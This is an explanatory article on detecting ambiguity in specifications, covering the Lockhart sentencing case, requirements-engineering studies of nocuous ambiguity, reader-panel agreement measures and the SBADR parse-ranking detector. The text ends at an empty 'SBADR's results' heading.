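# Detecting ambiguity in natural-language specifications and reward definitions

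## What makes a specification ambiguous

A specification is a text that states what a system, a party or a model must do. Software requirements, statutes, contracts, prompts and the rules that developers write for AI models are all specifications. People write most of them in ordinary language, so their sentences can be ambiguous. A sentence is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct readings, where a reading is a meaning that a competent reader could give it.

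Ambiguity detection means finding sentences with more than one reading before two people act on different readings. The methods fall into two families. One uses a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, and flags the sentence when the parser gives its top structures nearly equal scores. The other checks whether the readings differ in meaning or in what they require someone to do.

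In *Lockhart v. United States* (2016), the US Supreme Court had to choose between two readings of a sentencing law. The law sets a ten-year minimum for possessing child pornography if the offender has a prior state conviction for "aggravated sexual abuse, sexual abuse, or abusive sexual conduct involving a minor or ...". The phrase "involving a minor or ward" could limit all three crimes or only the last. New York had convicted Avondale Lockhart in 2000 of sexually abusing his 53-year-old girlfriend, so the ten-year minimum applied to him only if the phrase limited just the last crime. Without the minimum, his guidelines range was 78 to 97 months.

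Federal appeals courts had disagreed about the phrase. On 1 March 2016, the Supreme Court ruled, by six votes to two according to SCOTUSblog's *Lockhart v. United States*, that the phrase limits only "abusive sexual conduct", so the minimum applied. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's majority opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, relies on the rule of the last antecedent, a convention that a limiting phrase normally applies to the nearest item before it. She added that the three state crimes follow the order of the section headings in the federal chapter on sexual abuse. She also argued that the wider reading would make the list redundant, because either of the first two crimes, if committed against a minor, would already count as abusive sexual conduct involving a minor.

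Kagan (2016), dissenting in *Lockhart v. United States*, answered the majority with an example from ordinary speech: someone who hopes to meet "an actor, director, or producer involved with the new Star Wars movie" does not want an actor from some other film. The series-qualifier canon, a legal convention that applies a closing phrase to every item of a parallel list, supports the same reading. Kagan also pointed out that the majority's reading leaves the list just as redundant as her reading does.

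Most people seem to read sentences of this form the way Kagan does. Tobia (2025), in *Legal Ambiguities*, reports three experiments on sentences such as "Only cars and trucks with permits are allowed", in which readers generally applied "with permits" to both cars and trucks. This is good evidence about which reading is more common, but the statute is still ambiguous, since six justices and several appeals courts read it the other way.

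A closing phrase can make a software requirement ambiguous in the same way. Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001), in *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections*, give this requirement: "The product shall show the weather for the next 24 hours." If "for the next 24 hours" modifies "show", the product keeps displaying the current weather for a day. If it modifies "weather", the product displays a forecast. A team could build and test either version and believe it had followed the requirement.

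### Types of ambiguity

Berry, Kamsties and Krieger (2003), in their handbook *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification*, sort ambiguities by the source of the extra reading. Often the source is a single word with more than one sense. In requirements, the senses that cause trouble tend to be closer in meaning than those of "bank", the textbook example. Kamsties and colleagues describe a device on which, when two buttons are pressed, "the alarm is turned off". This could mean that the present noise stops or that the device can no longer raise an alarm at all.

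Attachment ambiguity arises when a phrase could modify either of two parts of a sentence. In "The police shot the rioters with guns", "with guns" could describe the rioters or how the police shot them.

In coordination ambiguity, "and" or "or" can group words in more than one way. "Young men and women" may include women of any age, or only young ones. Lockhart's statute has the same structure with the modifier at the other end. Mixing "and" with "or" can also make a sentence ambiguous, as Berry and colleagues show with an air-defence requirement. An aircraft must raise an alert if it is non-friendly and its mission is unknown or it has the potential to enter restricted airspace within five minutes. If N stands for non-friendly, U for unknown mission and P for potential to enter, the condition can be read as "N and (U or P)" or as "(N and U) or P". The two readings differ only for a friendly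 aircraft that might enter the airspace, which triggers an alert under the second reading but not the first. Tests that used only non-friendly aircraft would therefore miss the difference.

Compound nouns hide their grouping altogether. A "Tibetan history teacher" teaches the history of Tibet, or is a Tibetan who teaches history.

Words such as "all", "every" and "a" can make quantifier scope ambiguous. For example, "All sections have a hallway" may mean that the sections share one hallway or that each has its own.

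A pronoun is ambiguous when it has two possible antecedents. In "The trucks shall treat the roads before they freeze", "they" could refer to the trucks or the roads. Readers know what the trucks are for, so nearly all of them choose the roads.

Grammar also permits readings that people don't adopt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example "Someone is in a car accident every 10 seconds", which could mean that the same person is in every accident. Counting possible readings therefore overstates the practical problem. Researchers use the term nocuous, or harmful, ambiguity for cases in which different readers interpret the same text differently.

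A count of linguistic ambiguities can also miss most of the ambiguities in a specification. "Generate a dial tone" is clear to an engineer working in one country but ambiguous in an international telephone system, because national standards differ, and a reader cannot tell this from the wording alone. For one requirements document, Kamsties and colleagues report 4 linguistic ambiguities and 54 that a reader could see only with knowledge of the project or its field. A detector that looked only at the language could have found at most 7% of the total. This ratio comes from a single document and may not hold elsewhere.

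### Vagueness, underspecification and conflict

People often call a text ambiguous when it has a different fault. Suppose a company wants its backup server to warn someone when a backup fails. Its engineers could get the requirement wrong in four ways.

| Wording | Fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The server shall email administrators and operators on call within 60 seconds of a failed backup. | Ambiguity: "on call" may limit the operators only, or both groups. | Choose a reading and reword: "operators on call and all administrators". |
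| The server shall email the administrator promptly after a failed backup. | Vagueness: "promptly" has one meaning with no clear boundary. | Set a measurable limit, or name the person who decides. |
| The server shall send a notice within 60 seconds of a failed backup. | Underspecification: the sentence is clear but names no recipient. | Ask someone who knows, and add the missing fact. |
| The server shall email the administrator within 60 seconds of a failed backup. The server shall send no email between 22:00 and 06:00. | Conflict: each rule is clear, but no server can obey both when a backup fails at 02:00. | Rank the rules, or write an exception. |

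A fault remains if the repair addresses a different problem. Changing "60 seconds" to "30 seconds" in the top row doesn't clarify who receives the email, and defining "administrator" in a glossary doesn't specify what happens at 02:00.

Underspecification is easy to mistake for ambiguity because both leave a question open. Berry and colleagues illustrate the difference with "Sue is visiting her cousin" and "We finally reached the bank". The cousin may be a man or a woman, but the listener can understand the first sentence without deciding. To understand the second, the listener has to pick a sense of "bank", because the word has no general meaning that covers both rivers and money. Missing information becomes a fault only when someone needs it to act, as when a programmer has to send a notice and the specification doesn't include the destination.

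The line between ambiguity and vagueness is less settled. A vague word has borderline cases, such as a man of 180 cm who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not. Égré's *Vagueness* (2026) treats vagueness in words as a form of ambiguity, because "tall" allows many precise interpretations. Those interpretations lie close together ("taller than 185 cm", "taller than 186 cm"), whereas the two senses of "bat" are far apart. Égré models "tall" with a threshold drawn from a bell curve centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, so a man of 180 cm counts as tall with probability 50% and a man of 185 cm with probability about 84%. Whichever theory is right, ambiguity and vagueness differ in practice. An author who discovers an ambiguity can usually say which reading was meant, but one who wrote "promptly" may never have had a number in mind. Berry and colleagues warn that an arbitrary number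 can miss the essence of the requirement.

Kamsties and colleagues note that once a specification is in formal notation, a machine can detect inconsistencies and some kinds of incompleteness. Ambiguity, however, has to be detected before the translation, because the translator must choose one reading to write the formula. If that choice is wrong, the formal version is clear but describes the wrong system, and the client's experts often cannot read the notation well enough to notice.

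Several repairs for ambiguity are simple. An author can insert brackets, repeat the limiting words, or add a test case with its expected result. The author can also adopt a convention, such as that "and" always binds more tightly than "or", but Berry and colleagues insist that a convention works only if writer and reader both know it. Conventions can also conflict, as in *Lockhart*, where lawyers had two conventions for interpreting a phrase at the end of a list, and these led to opposite readings.

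### Acknowledged and unacknowledged ambiguity

An ambiguity is acknowledged when the people who rely on the text know that it has more than one reading. Some acknowledged ambiguities are deliberate. Mediators write them into peace agreements so that both sides can sign, and Berry and colleagues report that some requirements engineers defend leaving a question open while the customer's needs are still changing. The law has ways of handling an ambiguity once someone has found it. For example, courts in the British tradition interpret a doubtful contract term against the party that drafted it, which is why many contracts name all the parties as joint drafters. These practices all have drawbacks, but people at least know to ask which reading applies.

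When an ambiguity is unacknowledged, nobody asks for clarification. The reader takes the first meaning that comes to mind as the only one, which Berry and colleagues call unconscious disambiguation. Their main example is a requirement to shut off a tank's pumps if the water level "remains above 100 meters for more than 4 seconds". The rule could refer to the mean level over those four seconds, the median, the root mean square (a kind of average that gives extra weight to large values) or the minimum. The software engineers assumed the minimum without noticing the alternatives, but the tank had waves in it. If the level swings evenly between 98 and 106 metres, the mean is 102 and the pumps should stop, but the minimum is 98 and they keep running. Berry and colleagues admit that they missed the ambiguity too, since the preceding text did not mention waves.

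Telling inspectors to look harder doesn't help much. Many review checklists include "is the requirement ambiguous?", and Kamsties and colleagues object that a reader who is unaware of the second reading will answer no. Even people disputing a sentence's meaning can find their own reading obvious. Sotomayor called hers "straightforward", and Kagan thought everyone would understand the sentence her way.

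Unacknowledged ambiguity takes more work to fix because it is found late. Berry and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from software engineering that an error that takes one unit of work to fix in the requirements takes about 10 units during coding and about 200 after deployment. If someone notes an ambiguity in the requirements, they can ask the customer to resolve it while it is still easy to fix. An ambiguity that nobody has noticed tends to surface when two components fail to work together or when the deployed system fails.

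Lawyers make a related distinction between patent ambiguity, which is visible in the document itself, and latent ambiguity, which appears only in light of an outside fact. For example, a plain description of land is latently ambiguous if it fits two plots. Latent ambiguities easily go unacknowledged, but patent ones do too if the reader is quick and confident enough.

Training an AI system can involve the same unstated choice. A reward function is code that scores a learning system's behaviour, and training moves the system toward behaviour that scores higher. Whoever writes that code from a written definition has to pick one reading of each sentence, whether or not they notice the others.

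### Measuring detectors and disagreement

Kamsties and colleagues say the most effective check for ambiguity is to ask several stakeholders what a requirement means and compare their answers. This is practical only for small sets of requirements, which is why researchers want programs that pick out possibly ambiguous sentences. Kiyavitskaya, Zeni and colleagues, in *Requirements for Tools for Ambiguity Identification and Measurement in Natural Language Requirements Specifications*, argue that any such program will miss some ambiguities and flag some sentences that are fine, so a person has to make the final decision.

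Precision and recall measure those two kinds of error. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are ambiguous, and recall is the share of ambiguous sentences that the detector flags. If 20 of a specification's 200 sentences are ambiguous and a detector flags 30 sentences, 15 of them correctly, its precision is 15 out of 30, or 50%, and its recall is 15 out of 20, or 75%.

The base rate is the share of sentences that really are ambiguous, in this case 20 out of 200, or 10%. Precision depends heavily on it. Suppose the same detector is run on a more carefully written document, where only 4 of 200 sentences are ambiguous. At the same error rates, it catches 3 of the 4 and raises about 16 false alarms among the other 196. Recall is still 75%, but precision drops to about 16%.

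All these figures depend on someone knowing which sentences are truly ambiguous. Berry and colleagues discuss a test proposed by Davis, a writer on requirements, in which ten people each interpret a sentence. If they give more than one interpretation, the sentence is probably ambiguous. An eleventh person may always find another reading, but the test replaces one expert's opinion with a reader panel, meaning several people or models that judge the same text, whose disagreement can be measured.

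Shannon entropy is the usual measure. If a share *p* of the panel answers yes to a question and the rest answer no, the entropy in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

where a term with a share of zero counts as zero. Ten readers who all agree give 0 bits. A split of nine to one gives 0.47, eight to two gives 0.72, and five to five gives 1, the maximum for a yes/no question. Treating the Supreme Court as a panel of eight readers, its six-to-two split in *Lockhart* comes to 0.81 bits, though justices who confer and hear argument are hardly independent readers.

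Entropy measures how evenly a panel splits but doesn't identify the cause. If ten people split evenly over whether a man of 180 cm is tall, the entropy is 1 bit. It is also 1 bit if they split evenly over two readings of a closing phrase, but the two problems need different fixes. Low entropy also doesn't prove that a sentence is clear. A panel of the engineers who built the pump controller would have agreed on the minimum water level, giving an entropy of zero.

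## When ambiguity does harm: what readers actually disagree about

Almost any sentence longer than a few words has several parses, or grammatical analyses, but readers seldom notice more than one. A detector that flagged every sentence with a second parse would flag most of a specification, so a useful detector has to find the sentences that people read differently in practice.

In *Analysing Anaphoric Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements*, Yang, de Roeck and colleagues (2011) observe that a pronoun such as "it" or "their" could almost always refer to more than one noun phrase in the text, but that readers often agree on which one is meant. They found such pronouns in 1,642 of the 26,829 sentences in 11 requirements documents. In "A prototype exists for this process and it will be examined for reuse", every judge they asked took "it" to mean the prototype. But in "The MANUAL schema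 models the system behavior when it is in manual override mode", 13 people with software backgrounds split seven to six between the schema and the behaviour.

In *Identifying Nocuous Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements*, Chantree (2007) builds on the idea that human perception is the only valid criterion for judging ambiguity. An ambiguous sentence that all readers interpret the same way is harmless, or "innocuous" in the research literature, however many parses it has. Whether an ambiguity is harmless therefore depends on who reads it. Yang and colleagues point out that customers and programmers who know a field may all read a requirement the same way, while a translator working on the user manual reads it differently.

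### How much agreement counts as agreement

To study coordination ambiguity, Chantree and his colleagues collected 138 examples from requirements documents and showed them to 17 computing professionals, all academic staff or research students. One example was "architectural components and connectors". Linguists call the reading high attachment if "architectural" describes both nouns and low attachment if it describes only "components". For each example the judges could answer "high", "low" or "ambiguous".

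To turn the answers into a label, the researchers calculate the certainty of each reading, which is the share of judges who chose it. They then set an ambiguity threshold, τ. An example is harmless if one reading has a certainty above τ, and harmful if none does. Yang, de Roeck and colleagues (2010), in *A Methodology for Automatic Identification of Nocuous Ambiguity*, give the votes for two of the phrases:

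| Phrase | High | Low | "Ambiguous" | Highest certainty | Label at τ = 70% | Label at τ = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| security and privacy requirements | 12 | 1 | 4 | 71% | Harmless | Harmful |
| electrical characteristics and interface | 4 | 4 | 9 | 24% | Harmful | Harmful |

Twelve of the 17 judges (70.6%) took the first phrase to mean requirements about security and requirements about privacy. The phrase is therefore harmless at a certainty threshold of 70% but harmful at 75%. If one of the twelve had answered differently, the certainty would have been 65% and the phrase would have been harmful at both thresholds.

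A panel of 17 judges is too small to settle a difference of five percentage points. If the judges were a random sample of readers, a 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 47% to 87%. The raw votes are more useful than either label because anyone can use them to work out the label under a different threshold.

The threshold is adjustable because some projects can tolerate more ambiguity than others. Yang and colleagues contrast requirements for safety-critical systems with cookbooks. At a threshold of 70%, the ambiguity in the *Lockhart* sentencing law would count as harmless because six of the eight justices (75%) shared a reading, even though the dispute over its meaning reached the Supreme Court.

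The calculation also treats dissenting judges alike, whether they call a phrase ambiguous or choose a single reading. Four judges called "security and privacy requirements" ambiguous and one chose the low reading, but the label would be the same if all five had chosen the low reading. The second case is more dangerous in practice, because a reader who sees only the wrong meaning won't ask which one the writer intended. Chantree's thesis treats these unacknowledged ambiguities separately and tests how well a program can predict them.

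### Predicting how readers will split

To avoid surveying judges about every doubtful phrase, Chantree looked for clues that a program could use to predict their votes. The main clues come from how often words occur and which other words they occur with. He took these figures from the British National Corpus, a collection of more than 100 million words of modern English.

For "architectural components and connectors", the program checks how often writers join "components" and "connectors" with "and" or "or". If they do so often, the two nouns probably form a unit, and readers will probably apply "architectural" to both. This reading is also more likely if the nouns appear in similar contexts or share an ending. If "architectural" occurs much more often with "components" than with "connectors", readers are more likely to apply it only to "components".

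No single clue predicts the judges' votes well, so a classifier combines the clues. Its training labels come from applying a chosen threshold to the votes. Changing the threshold changes some of the labels, so the researchers then have to retrain and retest the classifier.

Chantree reports accuracy up to 28% better, at suitable thresholds, than baselines that give every phrase the same label. In 2010 Yang and colleagues added two clues, changed the learning algorithm and reported an average accuracy above 75%. That average makes the classifier look better than it is, because at very high or very low thresholds almost all the phrases have the same label and a baseline that always gives that label does just as well. The hardest test is at a threshold of about 58%, where half the phrases are harmful and a baseline is right half the time. The classifier's accuracy there was about 21% higher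 than the baselines'.

The same group then studied 200 pronouns, each with at least two possible antecedents. They recruited 38 computing professionals, 25 of them native English speakers, and at least 13 judged each pronoun. These judges agreed more than the coordination judges had. Half the pronouns counted as harmful only at a threshold of about 83%, compared with 58% for coordination.

In the 2011 version, the classifier uses 17 clues to decide whether each candidate is a likely, questionable or unlikely antecedent. The clues include whether the pronoun and candidate are both singular or both plural, whether they play the same grammatical role, how far apart they are, and whether the candidate appears in the section heading. Broadly, the program classifies a pronoun as harmless if one candidate is clearly more likely than the others. It treats borderline cases as harmful because the researchers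 agree with Berry and colleagues that a tool should find every ambiguity of its type, even if it raises false alarms.

| Threshold | Share of pronouns that are harmful | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 24% | 95% |
| 60% | 22% | 31% | 98% |
| 70% | 33% | 44% | 98% |
| 80% | 48% | 56% | 98% |
| 85% | 61% | 65% | 98% |
| 90% | 63% | 67% | 98% |
| 100% | 80% | 82% | 99% |

The classifier's recall is high, but flagging every pronoun would give a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the share in the second column. The classifier improves on that precision by only about 8 percentage points on average. At a threshold of 80%, it flags about 167 of the 200 pronouns and misses about two of the 96 harmful cases, so an analyst who trusted it would skip about 33 checks. A version that treats borderline cases less cautiously flags about 141 pronouns and misses about 14 harmful ones.

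The size of the panel probably explains why the harmful share rises so unevenly. With 13 judges, certainty can be 11/13 (84.6%) or 12/13 (92.3%) but nothing in between. Raising the threshold from 80% to 85% reclassifies every 11-to-2 split as harmful, which fits the jump from 48% to 61%. Raising it again to 90% changes almost nothing.

An analyst with little time should start with a low threshold, because only the most divided cases count as harmful at that setting. In one passage, Yang and colleagues recommend starting high and working down, but this contradicts their own definition.

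### Asking readers to find the ambiguities

The judges in these studies said what a sentence meant, and the researchers inferred from the answers whether it was ambiguous. In *Identifying and Classifying Ambiguity for Regulatory Requirements*, Massey, Rutledge and colleagues instead asked readers to find the ambiguities themselves. Their 17 participants took a graduate course on privacy at the Georgia Institute of Technology in spring 2014. Nine were mainly interested in building technology and eight in business or law.

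After a tutorial in the previous class, the students had 50 minutes to read 23 paragraphs, or 104 lines, of the US certification rules for electronic health records. For each ambiguity they found, they marked the line, chose one of six types (or "other"), and noted whether they thought it was intentional. They also said whether software engineers should be able to build a compliant system from each paragraph.

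The students found an average of 33.47 problems each, about one for every three lines. But Massey and colleagues define ambiguity broadly. Of these problems, 9.8 were cases of vagueness and 9.0 of incompleteness, so more than half were not ambiguities in the strict sense.

The students agreed only weakly on the number of problems of each type. The intraclass correlation for their counts was 0.316, which Massey and colleagues call fair. This measure is near 1 if the counts depend on what the students are rating and near 0 if they depend on who is rating it.

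On the simpler question of whether a paragraph was ambiguous at all, the students barely agreed more often than chance would predict. The measure here was Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the proportion of pairs of raters who agree, and Pₑ is the proportion that would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The students' kappa was 0.0446. If 60% of pairs would agree by chance, that kappa means about 62% agreed. The students all called one paragraph ambiguous, and all but one called a second ambiguous, but they agreed little about the other 21.

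The business and law group found 4.4 times as many words with two meanings as the technologists did, while the technologists found 1.8 times as many cases of missing information. Massey and colleagues suggest that the students' training may explain the difference. Fatigue or lack of time probably also affected the results, since one student marked 55 problems in the first eleven paragraphs and none in the last twelve.

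Some disagreement arose because one reader saw something the others missed. One paragraph of the regulation requires a system to "terminate an electronic session after a predetermined time of inactivity". Most students wondered how long the period should be. One noticed that "time" could also mean a time of day, in which case the system might log users off after closing time. Massey and colleagues had studied the regulation many times without noticing this. The reading may be unlikely, but a vote among 17 people would have discarded it as noise.

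Readers also don't always expect an ambiguity they notice to cause trouble. In 104 of the 216 cases where a student judged that engineers could build from a paragraph, the same student had marked an unintentional ambiguity in it. The students agreed no better than chance on whether a paragraph was fit to build from.

Massey and colleagues chose not to check the students' answers against an expert's. They argue that no authority can settle what is ambiguous, so a statement is ambiguous if a reader finds it so. Their doubt about experts is reasonable, since they had missed a reading themselves. But if one reader's report makes a sentence ambiguous, a detector's warning can't be a false alarm as long as one person agrees with it, and precision becomes a meaningless measure. Asking people what a sentence means, as Kamsties and colleagues recommend, is a better test because it can reveal an ambiguity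 that none of those people noticed.

### Does disagreement prove ambiguity?

Courts commonly call a provision ambiguous if it has more than one reasonable interpretation. In *Ambiguity in Law*, an *ABA Journal* column, Garner warns that disagreement alone doesn't prove ambiguity, because judges and lawyers can be mistaken. Textualists, who give priority to a law's wording, often argue that a text is ambiguous only if several readings survive after a court has used all the accepted tools of interpretation. Garner partly agrees, but he still counts persistent disagreement among careful readers as evidence of ambiguity. If three courts find three different "plain" meanings in one sentence, the sentence probably supports more than one serious reading.

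How strong that evidence is depends on who disagrees and why. A defendant facing a ten-year minimum sentence has a strong reason to look for a second reading, even one an ordinary reader would not see. Judges can have an incentive to avoid finding ambiguity. Garner notes that such a finding may bring in the rule of lenity, which favours the defendant in a criminal case, and that it makes the judge's own choice more visible. Court rulings would therefore be a poor source of labels for a detector, because they would contain too many ingenious arguments from the parties, and judges would rarely acknowledge ambiguity as often as they should.

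Survey judges have no stake in the answer, but they can be careless. In "Supervisors may only modify tasks they supervise to the agents they supervise", 12 of 13 judges took "they" to mean the supervisors and one chose the tasks. Tasks don't supervise anything, so that judge probably made a mistake. If the threshold required unanimity, that mistake would be enough for the sentence to be classified as harmfully ambiguous.

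Judges can also choose different words and mean the same thing. In one requirement from the 2011 study, a subsystem checks "the CCSDS parameters" and "stores these parameters if they are valid". When asked what "they" referred to, seven judges chose "the CCSDS parameters" and seven chose "these parameters". Both phrases name the same parameters, so the judges didn't disagree about what the system should do. Yang and colleagues trained a program to merge such answers, but it found only 74% of the matching pairs, so some false disagreements may remain.

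Missing context is harder to correct for. Seven of 13 judges could not decide what "it" meant in a sentence about a 24-bit identifier called L1ID. They saw only a short extract that left out the heading, "L1ID". An engineer with the whole document might have had no trouble.

Each of these mistakes wrongly adds sentences to the harmful group. A classifier trained on the labels then learns to predict judges' slips and survey conditions as well as ambiguity. Yang and colleagues advise a threshold between 70% and 90%, partly to allow for judges' mistakes. But the threshold is also meant to reflect how much ambiguity a project can tolerate, and one number can't serve both purposes well. A project that can tolerate no ambiguity would set the threshold at 100%, where a single careless answer can put a sentence in the harmful group. It would be better to show judges the surrounding text and ask dissenters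 to explain their answers before calculating the label.

Courts also lack a clear threshold for ambiguity. Garner points out that "reasonable" is vague and that legal doctrine almost never specifies how much support a competing reading needs. The ambiguity threshold at least expresses that amount as a number, though someone still has to choose it.

### When everyone agrees on the wrong reading

Readers can also agree with one another and still misunderstand the writer. Yang and colleagues discuss a procedure that must "convert the 24 bit image to an 8 bit image, then display it". If the customer wants to see the 24-bit image but all 13 judges take "it" to mean the 8-bit one, the certainty is 100% and the sentence counts as harmless at every threshold. Developers who read it the same way would build a system that displays the wrong image. The engineers in Berry and colleagues' pump example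 made the same kind of mistake.

The image requirement is ambiguous because its grammar permits the customer's reading. The panel misses the ambiguity because the customer, the only person who reads it that way, isn't on the panel. If the customer had instead written "8 bit" by mistake for "24 bit", the sentence would have only one reading, the wrong one. The votes would look the same in both cases, and also for a sentence with no fault.

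Agreement of this kind puts harmful sentences in the harmless group, which distorts the scores of any detector tested on the labels. A program that flagged the image requirement would be right, but the test would record a false alarm. The 98% recall in the pronoun study therefore covers only the cases on which the panel split, and does not measure how many misunderstandings between writers and readers the classifier would catch.

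The risk grows when the judges have similar backgrounds, since people with the same training tend to make the same assumptions. A panel of language models with similar training data could have the same weakness. Adding more judges of the same kind would not help, but a mixed panel might, especially if it included people from each group that has to use the document.

The most direct check is to ask the writer which reading they intended before anyone else answers, then compare the panel's answers with it. This would fit how Yang and colleagues imagine their tool being used. It would run like a spell checker while the author writes, because the author knows the intended meaning and can reword the sentence immediately. The check is much harder to apply to a statute, because hundreds of legislators may have voted for the same words with different readings in mind.

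## Parse ranking: flagging sentences whose best analyses score alike

Surveying readers is slow, and classifiers that predict readers' votes have to be trained on survey results. Parse ranking uses a statistical parser's scores instead of votes. The parser produces several parses of a sentence and scores each one, so a program can flag any sentence whose best parses score nearly the same.

Rival parses also show where the readings differ. Kiyavitskaya and colleagues had proposed two tools, one to flag potentially ambiguous sentences and another to show what is ambiguous about each. They tested this on one small requirements document, with a prototype of the first tool and a person doing the second tool's job. *Score-Based Automatic Detection and Resolution of Syntactic Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements* (Osama, Zaki-Ismail and colleagues, 2020) describes SBADR, a single program that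 does both jobs using parses from Stanford CoreNLP, a free collection of language-processing software.

### From scores to odds

Most parsers describe only a sentence's syntax, not its meaning (Kakkonen, 2007, *Framework and Resources for Natural Language Parser Evaluation*). A statistical parser uses a treebank, a collection of sentences whose grammatical structure people have annotated, to learn which structures are common.

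The simplest statistical parsers use a list of grammar rules, each with a probability. One rule might build a verb phrase from a verb and a noun phrase, and another from a verb, a noun phrase and a prepositional phrase. The probability of a parse tree is the product of the probabilities of its rules. These products are tiny, so parsers usually report their logarithms, which turns the multiplication into addition. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so the best parse has the score closest to zero.

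If parse A scores *a*, parse B scores *b* and the scores are natural logarithms, then

odds of A against B = e^(a − b).

Osama and colleagues analyze the weather requirement from Kamsties and colleagues, with the number spelled out: "The product shall show the weather for the next twenty-four hours." The top parse attaches "for the next twenty-four hours" to "weather", which describes a forecast, and scores −82.73. The runner-up attaches it to "show", which describes a display that runs for a day, and scores −82.94. If the scores are natural logarithms and these are the only two parses, the gap of 0.21 would give the forecast reading a probability of about 55%.

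The odds depend only on the rules that the two trees don't share. Suppose attaching the phrase to "weather" uses two rules with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10, and attaching it to "show" uses one rule with probability 0.025. The odds are then 0.030 to 0.025, or 1.2 to 1, whatever the rest of the sentence contains. The published scores follow this pattern. CoreNLP also returned copies of both trees with different labels on "twenty-four" and "hours", and the scores in all three matching pairs differed by 0.21 or 0.22.

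None of the rules in this calculation includes weather or hours. A grammar that simple would give the same odds for where the "with" phrase attaches in "eat the pizza with the anchovies" and "eat the pizza with the fork", although no reader would hesitate over either. Real parsers use some information about individual words, but a small gap between scores may still mean only that the two structures are about equally common in the training text.

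Parsers also make mistakes. Both top trees for the weather requirement label "hours" as a singular noun. The first tree with the correct plural label ranks fifth, 3.22 below the top score, which means the top tree is 25 times as likely by the parser's scoring. The error is harmless here because both readings contain it. Kakkonen wrote in 2007 that no parser could analyse unrestricted text from every genre and subject without errors, and a detector that relies on a parser inherits its errors.

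### How SBADR filters the parses

A close score alone would make a poor test, because many high-scoring parses are near-copies of one another. SBADR therefore collects up to 100 parses of each sentence and applies four filters:

1. **Broken trees.** SBADR discards a tree if its top label is a noun phrase, a verb phrase or a fragment instead of a clause, if it has a fragment inside it, or if it contains no verb phrase. Osama and colleagues drew up these signs of a broken tree after studying more than 1,000 parses.
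2. **Same structure.** SBADR strips the labels and redundant brackets from each tree and removes any tree with the same shape as a better one. Trees that differ only in whether "hours" is singular or plural count as one.
3. **Same word-to-word relations.** CoreNLP works out from each tree how the words depend on one another, for instance that "weather" is the object of "show". If two trees give the same relations, SBADR keeps the one with the higher score.
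4. **Close score.** SBADR keeps the best remaining parse and any others that score close enough to it.

If two or more parses remain, SBADR flags the sentence and shows the user each reading with brackets around the words that belong together. The user can then pick the intended one.

For the weather requirement, Osama and colleagues print the ten best parses. One is broken because it wraps the whole sentence in a noun phrase, and seven repeat the structure or relations of the top two. The top two give different readings, the forecast and the day-long display, and SBADR correctly flags the sentence as ambiguous.

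The full probability of a reading is the sum of the probabilities of every tree that expresses it, so throwing away copies discards some of the parser's evidence. The loss is trivial in this case, since adding the copies back moves the odds in favour of the forecast only from 1.23 to about 1.25.

### What "10%" means

Osama and colleagues say the fourth filter keeps trees whose scores are close, with a variance of about 10%. That description has several possible interpretations, and their pseudocode doesn't show which they used.

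In the pseudocode, SBADR multiplies the top score by 0.1 to get a threshold. For each remaining parse, it squares the difference between the parse's score and the mean of the scores accepted so far, and accepts the parse if the result is no larger than the threshold. But the scores are negative, so the threshold is too (−8.27 for the weather requirement), and a square can't be negative. As printed, the algorithm would reject every parse after the first and never flag a sentence, so it can't have produced the published results.

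Ignoring the minus sign fixes the first comparison, but the next step is also unclear. After accepting a parse, SBADR updates the mean and replaces the threshold with the "current variance", which the pseudocode doesn't define. The usual statistical variance doesn't match the result for the other sentence that Osama and colleagues trace, "I saw the boy with the telescope on the hill". With that definition, the threshold would drop to 0.15 or less after the second parse and the filter would keep only two parses, but SBADR keeps five.

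The filter does reproduce the published result if the threshold stays at a tenth of the running mean, without the minus sign:

| Parse | Score | Mean of accepted scores | Squared distance from mean | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −68.22 | – | – | – | Kept |
| 2 | −68.77 | −68.22 | 0.30 | 6.82 | Kept |
| 3 | −69.55 | −68.50 | 1.11 | 6.85 | Kept |
| 4 | −69.94 | −68.85 | 1.20 | 6.88 | Kept |
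| 5 | −71.28 | −69.12 | 4.67 | 6.91 | Kept |
| 6 | −73.12 | −69.55 | 12.73 | 6.96 | Dropped |

This is probably close to what SBADR does, although one sentence can't prove it. The top parse is 21 times as likely as the fifth, and the fifth would fail if measured from the top score, with a squared distance of 9.36. It passes because its distance is measured from the running mean, which parses 2 to 4 have pulled towards its score.

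The margin also loosens as sentences get longer. Every extra word adds negative terms to the total, and both traced sentences score roughly −7 per word. At that rate, the largest gap that a second parse can have looks like this:

| Words in sentence | Top score | Largest gap under the squared rule | Equivalent odds | Odds if the gap could be 10% of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −70 | 2.6 | 14 to 1 | 1,100 to 1 |
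| 20 | −140 | 3.7 | 42 to 1 | 1.2 million to 1 |
| 40 | −280 | 5.3 | 200 to 1 | 1.4 trillion to 1 |

The last column shows why the more obvious meaning of "within 10%" would be useless. The effect is milder under the squared rule, but a 40-word requirement can still be flagged because of a rival parse that would fall well short of the threshold in a short requirement.

Osama and colleagues want the margin to adapt to each sentence, because complex sentences involve more parsing decisions and their scores spread out more. But rival parses usually share most of those decisions, and the shared terms cancel when their scores are compared. If someone added an unrelated clause to the weather requirement, the odds between "show" and "weather" would stay much the same, but the wider margin would admit less likely parses. A fixed margin would avoid this, since a score gap of 2, for example, means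 odds of about 7 to 1 in a sentence of any length.

The squared rule depends on the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms, it accepts a second parse of the weather requirement if the best parse is at most 18 times as probable. If the parser reported the same probabilities as base-10 logarithms, the limit would be 79 times.

Osama and colleagues report that in their trials, figures below 10% lost correct readings and figures above 10% only added redundant or incorrect parses. They acknowledge that a fixed starting ratio reduces accuracy on sentences that need a tighter margin.

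### SBADR's results

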